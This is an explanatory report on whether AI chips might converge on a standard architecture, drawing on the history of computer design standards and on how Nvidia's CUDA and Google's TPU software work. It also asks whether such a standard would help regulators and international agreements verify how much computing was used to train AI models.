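# Will AI chips converge on a standard architecture, and would that make compute use easier to verify?

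## What is a standard architecture, and what is compute verification?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used. Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and AMD, Amazon and Huawei design others. A program compiled for one of these families will not run on another. More than once, most of a computing market with similar variety has ended up following a single design. Whether that happens to AI chips matters to the companies that buy and program them. It may also matter to governments, some of which now regulate AI models by the amount of computing used to train them but so far have no independent technical way to check that amount.

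### What an accelerator does in training

A neural network consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and these numbers are its parameters. To process text, a computer converts it into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another to produce an output, a process called the forward pass. During training, the computer then compares the output with the right answer and makes a backward pass through the same matrices to work out how each parameter should change. Training a large language model means doing this for trillions of tokens, the word fragments that make up its training text.

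Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. An accelerator has a dedicated matrix unit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time; Nvidia calls its version a tensor core. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single multiplication or addition, and they give a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). For many large language models the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI, approximates the total as

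C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter and token in the forward pass, plus about twice as many operations in the backward pass. One of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Developers train the largest models on thousands of linked chips because a single chip would take too long. The Commission puts the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes that a training run achieves half of that. At this pace, one H100 would take about 640 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which European law places extra duties on a model's developer. Ten thousand would take a little over three weeks. Each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the matrices, and the chips must exchange partial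 results at every step, so the network between them matters nearly as much as the chips.

### Architecture and its layers

Three terms for the design of a chip are easy to confuse. A chip's architecture is the instructions, memory layout and rules of execution that software depends on. Its microarchitecture is the internal circuitry that carries out the architecture, and a designer can change this circuitry without breaking software. Similarly, a pianist can play the same piece on an acoustic or a digital piano because the keyboard is the same, even though the two produce sound differently. The programming model is the picture of the machine that a programmer writes for. On a GPU, that picture is of many threads (small streams of instructions) running side by side and sharing a small, fast memory.

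A de facto standard is a design that most of a market follows because others already use it, rather than because a rule or standards body requires it. The piano keyboard is one example. For AI chips, such a standard could form at several layers.

| Layer | What a standard would fix | Present examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | How many bits a number takes up, and how they divide between range and precision | bfloat16, FP8 |
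| Instruction set | The elementary commands that the chip carries out | Separate sets for Nvidia, AMD and Google chips |
| Kernel language | How programmers write kernels, the small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication | CUDA (Nvidia's), HIP (AMD's), Triton |
| Framework | How researchers describe a whole model and its training | PyTorch, JAX |
| Chip-to-chip network | The links and protocols by which chips exchange results | NVLink, InfiniBand, Ethernet |
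| Security component | How a chip stores its keys and proves what it is and what software it runs | Nvidia's built-in component; the open designs OpenTitan and Caliptra |

Chips can converge at one of these layers without converging at another. A researcher can write a model in PyTorch and run it on Nvidia or AMD chips with few changes, because a portability layer (software that lets one program run on several kinds of chip) handles the differences. But Nvidia and AMD chips still run different instructions and have different security components.

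Intel and AMD have for decades sold CPUs that share a basic instruction set, x86, and run the same programs, but the two companies have not settled on a common way for a processor to prove what it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Intel's SGX, which isolates a single process, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine. Whether a standard AI chip would be easier to inspect therefore depends on which layer the standard covers.

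A design can also be standard across makers or across generations. Agreement across makers means that chips from different companies share a layer, as Intel's and AMD's processors do. Stability across generations means that a company's new chips still support what its old ones did. Nvidia has much of this stability without sharing a design with other makers. It changes its chips' native instructions between generations, but its compilers and drivers translate older programs, so customers see continuity at one layer while the layer beneath changes. An inspector with a tool for reading one Nvidia model would need stability to use it on the next model, and agreement across makers to use it on Google's chips.

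### What a verifier would check

Compute verification means checking claims about how much computing someone did, on which chips and for what purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, borrows two terms from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, runs the chips and makes the claims, and the verifier checks them. The prover first declares which computing clusters it owns and what it has used them for.

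One is the total FLOP of a training run. Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, the European Commission offers one based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the average share of that peak that the run achieved. A prover can misstate any of the four. Even an honest prover has to be careful with H, because it depends on the number format. An H100's peak rate roughly doubles when it uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The legal total also differs from the number of operations the chips perform. Developers often have chips calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, and the Commission lets them leave out the repeated operations. They may also leave out failed experiments whose results they discard, but they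 must include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. A meter built into the chip would count all of these operations alike, so someone would still have to work out which ones belong in the legal total.

A verifier who doubts a total can go beyond checking the arithmetic and ask for re-execution, which means running a sample of the claimed computation again to see whether the result matches.

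Showing that no undeclared training took place is harder, because even an accurate account of one run is no evidence about a run that the prover left out. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into showing that the known data centres did nothing large beyond what the prover declared and showing that no hidden clusters exist. They reason that a prover intent on cheating will target whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. They also limit their proposals to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Many verification methods rely on sampling and approximation, so a small violation could be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

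The remaining claim is about which chips are being used or where they are. A chip can support such a claim by attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. The signature is only as trustworthy as the root of trust, the small security component that holds the device's keys. Ansari notes that Nvidia fuses these keys into the H100 at manufacture. For location, he describes a method in which trusted servers send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. He cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would suffice, at a cost below $1 million over several years, though he treats dedicated equipment for faking the responses as an open concern. Identity also matters for the other two claims, because a verifier needs to know the number and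 type of chips to fill in N and H.

Baker and colleagues sort the possible technical methods of verification by where they are located. On-chip mechanisms are features built into the accelerator, such as attestation or a log of its activity. Off-chip mechanisms are devices placed around it, such as taps on the network cables or sensors that record power use. They add a third group that needs no special hardware: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. A standard chip design would affect these groups to very different degrees, and would hardly affect the third.

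### Who wants the checks

Regulators have the most immediate use for them. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The threshold is unchanged in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a web edition of the law as amended to 27 July 2026. The Commission can amend the threshold, and critics consider it out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

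Providers supply the figures that determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The Commission's guidelines let a provider use any estimation method, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% in the provider's "best judgement", and ask it to document its assumptions. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, enough to trigger the extra duties, and still be within that margin.

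*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways in which providers might escape the rules: reporting too little compute for a run, or not reporting the run. To detect underreported compute, it suggests that the regulator compare estimates made by different methods, such as one from hardware and one from parameters, and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch careless misreporting, but a provider that lowered both estimates by the same proportion would pass unless the regulator had another source, such as the run's energy use.

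Governments outside the EU have also relied on self-reporting. In April 2026, Ansari compared the EU's law with a 2023 US executive order, which required reports above a compute threshold until a new order revoked it in January 2025, and with Britain's voluntary testing of models before release. None of the three had set up an independent technical means of confirming reported compute. The EU has since strengthened its enforcement. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, amendments that took effect in July also allow the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, to compel information and carry out inspections.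 The Commission can therefore question a provider's compute figure and punish a false one, which it could not do a year ago, but it still relies on the provider to supply that figure.

Verifying an AI agreement between states would be harder, because a government may control the chips, the data centre and the staff. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect inspectors to look for two kinds of violation, training runs above an agreed FLOP limit and data centres that break agreed limits on size. They list ten verification methods and class only two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chip, as hardware-dependent. That count understates the chip's role, because according to the paper, inspectors visiting a data centre would probably not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips there kept logs of their activity.

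Governments have a reason to want ways of verifying compute use before any treaty exists. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from restraint but neither can safely hold back without knowing what the other is doing. They credit new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort, much of it spent building and installing verification hardware.

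That hardware would have to work with whatever accelerators are in use at the time, which raises two questions. Will AI chips settle on a standard architecture, and if so, at which layers? And would a standard architecture make it easier to check how much computing went into a model?

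## How did earlier computer designs become standards?

In the early 1960s, customers who outgrew a computer often had to rewrite their programs for the next one. IBM alone had several lines of machines, and programs written for one line generally did not run on another. IBM solved this by keeping the part of the computer that programs depend on the same across its machines and letting engineers vary the rest.

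### One architecture, six machines

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of six models that ran the same programs even though their performance varied by a factor of 50. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) credits this compatibility to the explicit separation of architecture from internal circuitry.

Under their definition of compatibility, a valid program that ran on one model had to run on any other, larger or smaller, that had the memory, attached devices and optional features the program needed. The program could not depend implicitly on how long its instructions took. IBM's programming manual listed the results that programmers could rely on, and a program that broke the manual's rules could produce different results on different models.

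The machines that met this contract differed greatly inside. The smallest, the Model 30, moved data through its processor 8 bits at a time, and the Model 70 moved 64. Five of the models carried out instructions by looking up control steps in a read-only memory, while the Model 70 used conventional circuits.

A shared architecture forced the designers to choose between the needs of large and small machines. Users of large computers more often wanted high precision, but long numbers slowed small computers badly, because multiplication time on those machines grew with the square of a number's length. The designers considered a single 48-bit format for floating-point numbers, then settled on two formats, of 32 and 64 bits. The architecture also required every model to represent these numbers in base 16 rather than base 2. This simplified the circuits and sped up addition, but it cut the guaranteed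 precision of the 32-bit format from 24 bits to the equivalent of 21.

The designers were willing to make the new line incompatible with IBM's existing products, if necessary, to give customers a dependable base for a decade of planning and programming. They expected the savings from compatibility among the new machines to make up for its handicaps. IBM could prepare supporting software for the whole family, customers could share programs, and a small machine could serve as a backup for a large one.

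System/360 became IBM's most profitable product, according to the Computer History Museum. Its software was harder to unify than its instructions. IBM had meant to run variations of one operating system on all the models, but that system was late, and the smallest machines needed three special systems. *Case study*, a retrospective in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the architecture as still viable after 23 years and two major revisions of the product line.

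### x86 and ARM

IBM owned System/360 and built most of the machines that used it, while the x86 instruction set spread through many companies. Intel introduced x86 with the 8086 processor in 1978, and IBM chose a close variant, the 8088, for its 1981 personal computer. IBM obtained the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to license it to others, and rival manufacturers soon sold computers that ran the same programs. IBM also wanted a second supplier of processors, so Intel licensed the design to AMD. Sales of compatible computers enlarged the market for x86 programs, and the new programs gave buyers more reason to choose compatible computers.

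Since the mid-1990s, Intel and AMD processors have translated x86 instructions into simpler internal operations before carrying them out, which let the companies change the circuits while old programs kept running. Steady improvement also protected general-purpose processors from specialised rivals. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the next generation of general-purpose chips could quickly wipe out a specialised machine's advantage, which made it hard to justify investing in specialised machines.

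The ARM instruction set spread through licensing. Its owner, also called Arm, sold licences rather than chips for most of its history. Some customers bought a finished processor design, while others, including Apple, bought the right to design their own processors around the instructions. Abraham and Okoli (2026), in *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture*, attribute ARM's success to an instruction set definition precise enough that programs run on every maker's chips, yet loose enough that makers can design very different circuits.

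Many makers wanted to use ARM because it suited mobile phones, its first mass market, where low power use mattered and buyers had no x86 programs to keep. Its later move into personal computers took a deliberate push. Apple began to switch its Macs from x86 to ARM in 2020 and supplied software that translated old programs. It could do this because it controlled the new chips, the operating system and the main programming tools.

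### Increasing returns

The feedback between users and software is an example of what the economist W. Brian Arthur called increasing returns, in which each adoption of a technology makes the next one more attractive. This can happen because makers learn from use and improve the product, or because users benefit directly from each other, as when a railway can connect to more lines because they share its track gauge. Many other technologies become less rewarding as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, grows more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites.

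*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. The winning side can't be predicted and need not be the better one. Small inducements to individual drivers would not reverse the result.

His model, published in its final form by Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, makes the process exact. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses technology A or technology B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The payoff from either technology is

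payoff = v + r × n

where v is the technology's natural value to that buyer, n the number of people who have already adopted it and r the benefit that each of them adds.

Suppose that some buyers value B at 10 and A at 7, that others have the opposite values, and that each existing adopter of a technology adds r = 0.4 to its value. If A has 12 adopters and B has 7, a buyer who prefers B would get 11.8 from A and 12.8 from B, so she chooses B. But if A's lead grows to eight, the lead is worth 3.2 to her, more than her natural preference of 3, and she chooses A. Every later buyer does the same, so the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, shows that lock-in happens once the lead exceeds the difference in natural value divided by r, which here is 3 / 0.4 = 7.5.

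Until that point, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. From an even start, either technology is equally likely to win, and lock-in takes 64 buyers on average. If chance puts A four buyers ahead, its probability of winning rises to 75%, although the technology itself hasn't changed.

Arthur's simplifications matter for chips. His buyers cannot wait, and their payoffs depend only on earlier adopters, so they have no reason to forecast what later buyers will do. He also assumes that both technologies are open to all. He notes that this assumption does not fit patented and proprietary techniques, because their owners can set a price. It therefore does not fit System/360 or x86, which both had owners.

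### Does the worse design win?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), accept that early choices can shape later ones but doubt that markets often get stuck with a design that people know to be worse. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones:

- In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm.
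- In the second, people later regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- In the third, a better outcome was feasible and someone knew enough to choose it, yet the market did not reach it.

Only the third degree is a market failure, and they find little evidence for it.

They test the idea on another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster as it spreads. Suppose each adoption of A raises its payoff by 0.1, and each adoption of B raises its payoff by 0.3. With 30 adopters each, the two would have equal payoffs, and with 100 each, B's would be 34 and A's 20. Yet the first adopter chooses A, the second does the same for a payoff of 10.1, and nobody adopts B.

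Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone who knew these numbers could profit from them. If B had an owner, the owner could pay early buyers to adopt it. With these numbers, and if A's owner did not respond, the first 20 buyers would need subsidies of about 63 in total. Over 100 buyers, B would create about 390 more in total value than A. A's owner could also offer subsidies, but would have less value to fund them with.

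They also argue that well-informed buyers who expect many others to follow would all choose B. This holds if the buyers can coordinate, but if they choose at the same time and each expects the rest to pick A, each does better by picking A too. Arthur (1989) finds that rational expectations about other people's choices can even make lock-in more likely.

The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis more directly. Sony's Betamax had an early lead over VHS, though people often cite VHS as an inferior format that won because it was ahead early. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The VHS recorders that RCA introduced in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two, and within months they were outselling it. The two formats were otherwise technically similar. However, most buyers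 at that stage were probably choosing their first recorder and had few tapes to abandon, while a company with years of software written for one chip has more to lose by switching.

The objection is mainly about whether lock-in does harm. It does not rule out a market settling on one design and keeping it for a long time. It also suggests that where designs have owners, the outcome depends on pricing and investment as well as chance.

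### A missing bridge for parallel computing

System/360, x86 and ARM were all first designed for sequential computing, in which a processor works through one stream of instructions. Valiant (1990) attributed the success of sequential computing to a common model, the von Neumann machine, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from memory and carries out the instructions in order. Software writers could translate their languages efficiently into programs for this machine, and engineers could build it efficiently, without either group knowing much about the other's work. Valiant called this kind of link between software and hardware a bridging model.

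Parallel computers, in which many processors work at once, had no equivalent. Every design had its own way of moving data between processors, so a program that was fast on one could be slow on another. The main theoretical model of the period, the parallel random access machine, was little help to engineers because it ignores the time that communication takes, as Bisseling and Yzelman note in *Thinking in Sync*.

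Valiant proposed the bulk-synchronous parallel model, or BSP, to fill this gap. A BSP computer has processors with their own memories, a network that carries messages between them, and a way to synchronise them. It works in rounds called supersteps. In each one, every processor computes on data it already holds and exchanges messages with others. No processor may start the next superstep until all have finished the current one.

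Two numbers describe the time the machine spends on communication. The first, g, is the time needed per message, measured in units of one local operation. If no processor sends or receives more than h messages in a superstep, the exchange takes g × h units. The second, L, is the interval at which the machine checks whether every processor has finished the superstep.

Suppose that in one superstep each processor performs 1,000 operations, then sends and receives 50 messages. Each operation takes one unit of time, each message takes four (g = 4), and the machine checks every 500 units whether all the processors have finished (L = 500). Computing takes 1,000 units and communication takes 200, so the processors finish at 1,200 and the superstep ends at the next check, at 1,500. With a slower network, where g = 16, communication takes 800 units and the superstep ends at 2,000. A programmer who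 knows g and L can work this out for any machine without knowing how its network is built.

The model hides most other details only if the program divides its work among many more virtual processors than the machine has real ones, a condition Valiant calls parallel slackness. If each real processor sends one request to a random memory unit, some units receive several requests and others none, and the imbalance grows with the size of the machine. With enough requests per processor, the load evens out to within a constant factor. Under Valiant's rule, a machine with 1,024 processors needs about 10,000 virtual ones. He also warned that as a machine grows, spending on communication hardware has to rise faster than spending on processors.

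Valiant wrote that a major purpose of a bridging model between hardware and software is "simply to act as a standard on which people can agree". His bulk-synchronous parallel (BSP) model influenced programming systems, including Google's Pregel, which analyses large networks of linked data, but chipmakers never adopted it as a common target. Training large AI models usually follows the BSP pattern, with accelerators waiting for each other at every step.

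### The turn to multicore chips

For several decades the lack of a bridge did little commercial harm, because sequential processors kept getting faster. In the mid-2000s, chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating their chips, so they began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip.

In 2006, researchers at Berkeley published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*. Chipmakers planned to double the number of cores with each generation while keeping old programs compatible. The researchers thought this might work for two to eight processors but expected diminishing returns at 16 and 32. They recommended aiming for thousands of cores per chip, built from the processing elements that give the most computing per watt and per unit of silicon area. They also recommended that programs not depend on the number of processors, and that chip designers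 leave out any feature that greatly affects speed or energy use unless programmers could measure the effect with counters.

GPUs came closest to this recommendation. They have thousands of simple arithmetic units, and a program written for many threads can run on a smaller or larger GPU. However, the most widely used software for writing such programs, CUDA, belongs to one company, Nvidia. The forecast for ordinary processors was too pessimistic, at least in data centres. Some server chips now have more than a hundred cores, and operators keep them busy largely by running many separate tasks at once, which avoids the problem of dividing up a single program.

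Valiant proposed a new model in *A bridging model for multi-core computing* (2011). Programmers of sequential computers could reuse textbook algorithms and portable software when the hardware changed, but multicore programmers had no equivalent. The model describes a machine as nested levels, in which cores share a small memory, groups of cores share a larger one, and so on. Each level has its own number of components, memory size, communication rate and synchronisation cost. An algorithm that takes these values as inputs can adapt to different chips. Unlike an instruction set, the model does not let a program compiled for one maker's chip run on another's.

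### Designs that did not become standards

Despite its commercial advantages, Intel failed to replace x86 in large computers, largely because its new design, Itanium, ran customers' existing x86 programs slowly. Intel developed Itanium with Hewlett-Packard and launched it in 2001. Its new 64-bit instruction set relied on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, to find operations that could run in parallel, and they often could not find enough. In 2003 AMD offered a 64-bit extension of x86 that ran old programs at full speed, and Intel adopted a compatible version the next year. Itanium remained on sale for years in a small market.

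The Cell processor, designed by Sony, Toshiba and IBM, had a large market from the start because Sony put it in the PlayStation 3, launched in 2006. One general-purpose core directed up to eight simpler ones, each with 256 kilobytes of its own memory. The simpler cores were fast, but programmers had to divide up the work and write instructions to move data in and out of each core's memory. IBM used a version of Cell in Roadrunner, the first supercomputer to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but dropped plans for a more powerful Cell, and Sony chose an x86 processor for its next console.

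Cell had few ready-made libraries to save programmers the effort of learning the chip, and no lasting series of compatible chips on which they could keep using what they learned. The small memories that programmers had to manage themselves do not fully explain its failure, because Abraham and Okoli find such memories in the GPUs of all four makers they study: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple.

OpenCL, by contrast, began as a shared standard. Apple proposed it, and the Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published the first version in 2008 so that one program could run on GPUs and other processors from many makers. Abraham and Okoli point out that OpenCL does not specify how the hardware behaves beneath the programming interface. Developers who need high speed must therefore tune their code for each maker's chips. Code that uses portable interfaces often reaches only 50% to 80% of the speed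 of code written for one maker's chips.

An experiment by the same researchers illustrates why. They took a program that combines about 17 million numbers into a single result and limited it to basic operations that all four makers' GPUs share. On an Apple M1, it ran at 97.8% of the speed of a version tuned for that chip. On an Nvidia T4, it reached only 62.5%, because it could not use an instruction that lets threads exchange values directly. Abraham and Okoli did not test OpenCL itself. They also compared against simple hand-written programs rather than the makers' own libraries, so the loss for heavily optimised code could be larger. OpenCL also lacked full support from Nvidia, the leading maker, which put more effort into CUDA.

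### Conditions for a standard

These cases suggest five conditions for a standard. The conditions are only hypotheses, because the cases are few and well known, but each leads to a question that can be answered with evidence about AI chips.

| Condition | Evidence from earlier designs | Test for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A precise contract between hardware and software | System/360 and ARM had one; OpenCL left hardware behaviour open | Does one compiled program run correctly on different chips, without changes? |
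| Little loss of speed | System/360 models had to compete with specialised machines; portable GPU code often runs well below native speed | How close does portable code come to code tuned for one chip? |
| Continuity between generations | x86 kept old programs running; Itanium ran them slowly and Cell had no lasting line of successors | Do existing programs run well on a maker's new chips? |
| Benefits that grow with adoption | x86 computers attracted programs, which attracted more buyers | Do buyers stay with the leading design when a rival offers more computing for the same money? |
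| Permission for others to build it | Intel licensed x86 to AMD; Arm licensed its instruction set widely | Can a second company legally and practically make compatible chips? |

The first and third conditions are the easiest to check, because someone can test them by running a compiled program on another chip. The fourth is harder, because buyers may stay with a design for its software or simply because it is the better product, and their reason becomes clear only when a rival is clearly cheaper or faster. The fifth matters only for a standard shared between makers. IBM made System/360 a lasting standard mainly through its own machines, and a company that met the other four conditions could do the same with an AI chip even if its competitors' designs remained incompatible.

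## Why is most AI software tied to Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia has come closest to doing with AI chips what IBM did with System/360. The layer it keeps stable for programmers is part of CUDA, a platform of languages, compilers and libraries that Nvidia released in 2007 so that people could use its graphics chips for general computing. Nvidia's tools compile CUDA programs only for Nvidia's chips. Most people who train AI models never write CUDA programs, but the software they use depends on many that engineers have spent years tuning for Nvidia hardware.

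### How a CUDA program runs

An ordinary processor runs the main program and launches kernels on the GPU. Each launch starts many threads, often millions. They all run the same code, and each uses its own number to find the data it should work on. To add two lists of a million numbers, a programmer writes the code for adding one pair and launches a million threads.

The programmer groups the threads into blocks of up to 1,024. As Nvidia's *Programming Model* explains, all the threads in a block run on one streaming multiprocessor, one of the tens or hundreds of small processors in the GPU. They can exchange data there through a small, fast shared memory. The GPU may run the blocks in any order, so a block generally cannot rely on another's results. This lets the same program run on GPUs of different sizes, with a small GPU running a few blocks at a time and a large one running many.

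Within a block, threads run in groups of 32, called warps. In CUDA's programming model, the threads of a warp all carry out the same instruction at the same time. If half of them need to take one branch of the code and half another, the warp goes through both branches in turn, and half its threads sit idle each time. A programmer can ignore warps and still get correct results, but the program will probably be slow.

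PTX, a virtual instruction set that no chip runs directly, lets CUDA programs run on GPUs that did not exist when the programs were compiled. A compiler first translates CUDA code into PTX and then into binary code for a particular GPU. According to Nvidia's *The CUDA platform*, binary code compiled for version 8.6 of the company's hardware will not load on version 9.0. But if the program also includes its PTX code, the driver on the new machine translates that code for the new GPU when the program starts.

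This guarantee has had an exception since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In a post for developers, Nvidia describes a small set of features, mostly for programming tensor cores, that work only on the exact GPU version that introduced them. PTX that uses Hopper's set will not run on any later GPU. The next generation, Blackwell, added a second set that works on related chips within the generation. Most developers never encounter either restriction because they use libraries that contain alternative code for other versions. Old CUDA programs keep running, but programmers have to rewrite the fastest kernels for each generation. Nvidia usually does this for the standard libraries.

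### A matrix multiplication, step by step

To compute each number in a matrix product C = A × B, a GPU multiplies one row of A by one column of B, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The simplest kernel gives each number in C its own thread. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (2022), by the engineer Simon Boehm, starts with this kernel, using matrices of 4,092 rows and columns on an Nvidia A6000. Without caching, the 16.7 million threads would fetch 548 gigabytes from the GPU's main memory, although the job requires moving only 268 megabytes.

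Tiling removes most of the repeated fetching. The programmer cuts C into tiles of 32 × 32 numbers and assigns a block of 1,024 threads to each. The block then repeats three steps:

1. Each thread copies one number from A and one from B into shared memory, so that the block holds a 32 × 32 tile of each matrix.
2. The threads wait until all of them have finished copying.
3. Each thread multiplies its row of the A tile by its column of the B tile and adds the 32 products to a running total.

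The block waits again, then moves on to the next pair of tiles. Because 32 threads now use each number fetched from main memory, the worst case falls from 548 gigabytes to about 17. Nvidia's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* measures a small version of this kernel on a V100. Holding tiles of both matrices in shared memory raised the kernel's effective memory bandwidth from 119.9 to 195.5 gigabytes per second.

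Tiling would help on any chip with a small, fast memory, but the tile width of 32 comes from Nvidia's hardware. At this width, one warp handles one row and reads 32 neighbouring numbers, which the GPU can combine into a single transfer. Because each row belongs to one warp, one version of Nvidia's kernel also synchronises only the threads within each warp instead of waiting for the whole block. A direct translation of this shortcut could give wrong answers on Intel's GPUs, where Abraham and Okoli found lockstep groups of 8 to 16 threads. Two or more groups would share a row, and one could read a number before another had written it.

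The layout of shared memory also matters. On Nvidia's GPUs, it is divided into 32 banks that each handle one request at a time, and neighbouring numbers go to neighbouring banks. When 32 threads use a row of the tile, each has its own bank, but the numbers in a column are 32 places apart, so they all sit in the same bank and the threads have to take turns. Programmers can fix this by padding the tile with an unused column, which makes each row 33 places long and puts each entry in a column in a different bank. In Nvidia's test, which multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, padding raised the bandwidth from 140.2 to 199.4 gigabytes per second. It doesn't always help, even on Nvidia's chips. Abraham and Okoli removed the padding and other Nvidia-specific features from a similar kernel on a T4 and found that it ran 26% faster, which they attribute to the shared memory that padding wastes.

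None of these kernels uses the tensor cores, where code is most closely tied to particular hardware. Hopper has an instruction that lets several warps multiply large tiles together, and Triton's *Warp-Group MMA*, a tutorial for a kernel language, calls it "Hopper-specific". The instruction runs in the background, so in the fastest Hopper kernels some warps only fetch the next tiles while others multiply. These kernels also reassign most of the fetching warps' registers (the fastest storage on the chip) to the multiplying warps.

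*HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested the same division of labour on AMD's MI355X. AMD's chip splits its registers evenly among the groups of threads and cannot reassign them, so the fetching groups tie up registers they barely use. The best kernel of this kind reached 1,278 trillion FLOP/s. A kernel in which every group did both jobs reached 1,610, slightly above the 1,570 that Nvidia's own library reached on its B200. The AMD chip still used a smaller share of its peak rate, which is about 2,500 against the B200's 2,200. But most of the loss in the first attempt came from using a design made for Nvidia's hardware.

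### What a company would have to replace

A company leaving Nvidia has to replace five things, and they differ greatly in cost.

The source code is often the easiest part to move to other chips. AMD's equivalent of CUDA uses nearly the same commands under different names, and automatic tools can translate most of them. Code written directly in PTX needs more work.

Tuned libraries are much harder to replace. Boehm's first kernel ran at 1.3% of the speed of cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library. Changing which thread computes which number raised that to 8.5%, and using tiles in shared memory raised it to 12.8%. Having each thread compute a small block of results brought it to 68.7%, and several more rounds of tuning brought it to 93.7%. A correct kernel can be 75 times slower than a good one, even for an operation this simple. Tuning also takes specialists time. According to Hu and colleagues, two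 years passed between the release of the H100 and the first open-source kernels to reach its peak speed on attention, the operation that relates the tokens in a text to each other. A new chip also needs kernels for many other operations. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts almost 200 in PyTorch's core set and more than 540 in all.

Large training runs also depend on software for exchanging results between chips. AMD's library for this uses the same commands as Nvidia's, NCCL, so programs need few changes to run on AMD chips. However, the library's speed depends on the cables and switches between the chips, so an operator who has tuned a large Nvidia cluster must redo much of that work when moving to AMD.

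Debugging tools help engineers find out why a program is wrong or slow. Boehm used Nvidia's profiler to see that his threads were mostly waiting for shared memory. AMD has a profiler too, and Hu and colleagues used it to trace one slow kernel to bank conflicts. They had more trouble with missing documentation. On AMD's recent GPUs, the number of banks and the order in which threads take turns depend on the instruction. The manual does not give the order, so Hu and colleagues had to write a program to work it out.

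The fifth cost is trained staff. Hu and colleagues report that a handful of experts write AMD's fastest kernels in assembly language, the chip's own instructions. Many more engineers know CUDA.

A typical PyTorch user writes no kernels and so barely faces the first of these costs. PyTorch's AMD version still calls the accelerator "cuda", so many scripts run unchanged. The user notices the libraries when a model runs slowly or an operation is missing. Add-on packages can also cause trouble because many contain their own kernels. Communication and debugging become serious concerns once a run spans many chips. Someone adapting a standard model on one GPU could switch to AMD in an afternoon, while a company training a new design on thousands of chips would face all five costs.

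### Google's compiler

Google instead gave most of the work for its TPUs to a compiler called XLA. A researcher describes a model in a framework such as JAX, without specifying how the chip should run it. XLA takes the whole computation and merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to go to main memory. It also sets the layout of each matrix and schedules data transfers. It can divide a model among many chips and add the communication between them.

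The TPU needs this planning more than a GPU does. When a warp has to wait for data, a GPU's hardware switches to another warp that is ready. A TPU leaves more of the scheduling to software. The compiler has to fill each instruction with operations for several different parts of the chip. It also has to move data between several levels of on-chip memory, whereas a GPU relies partly on automatic caches.

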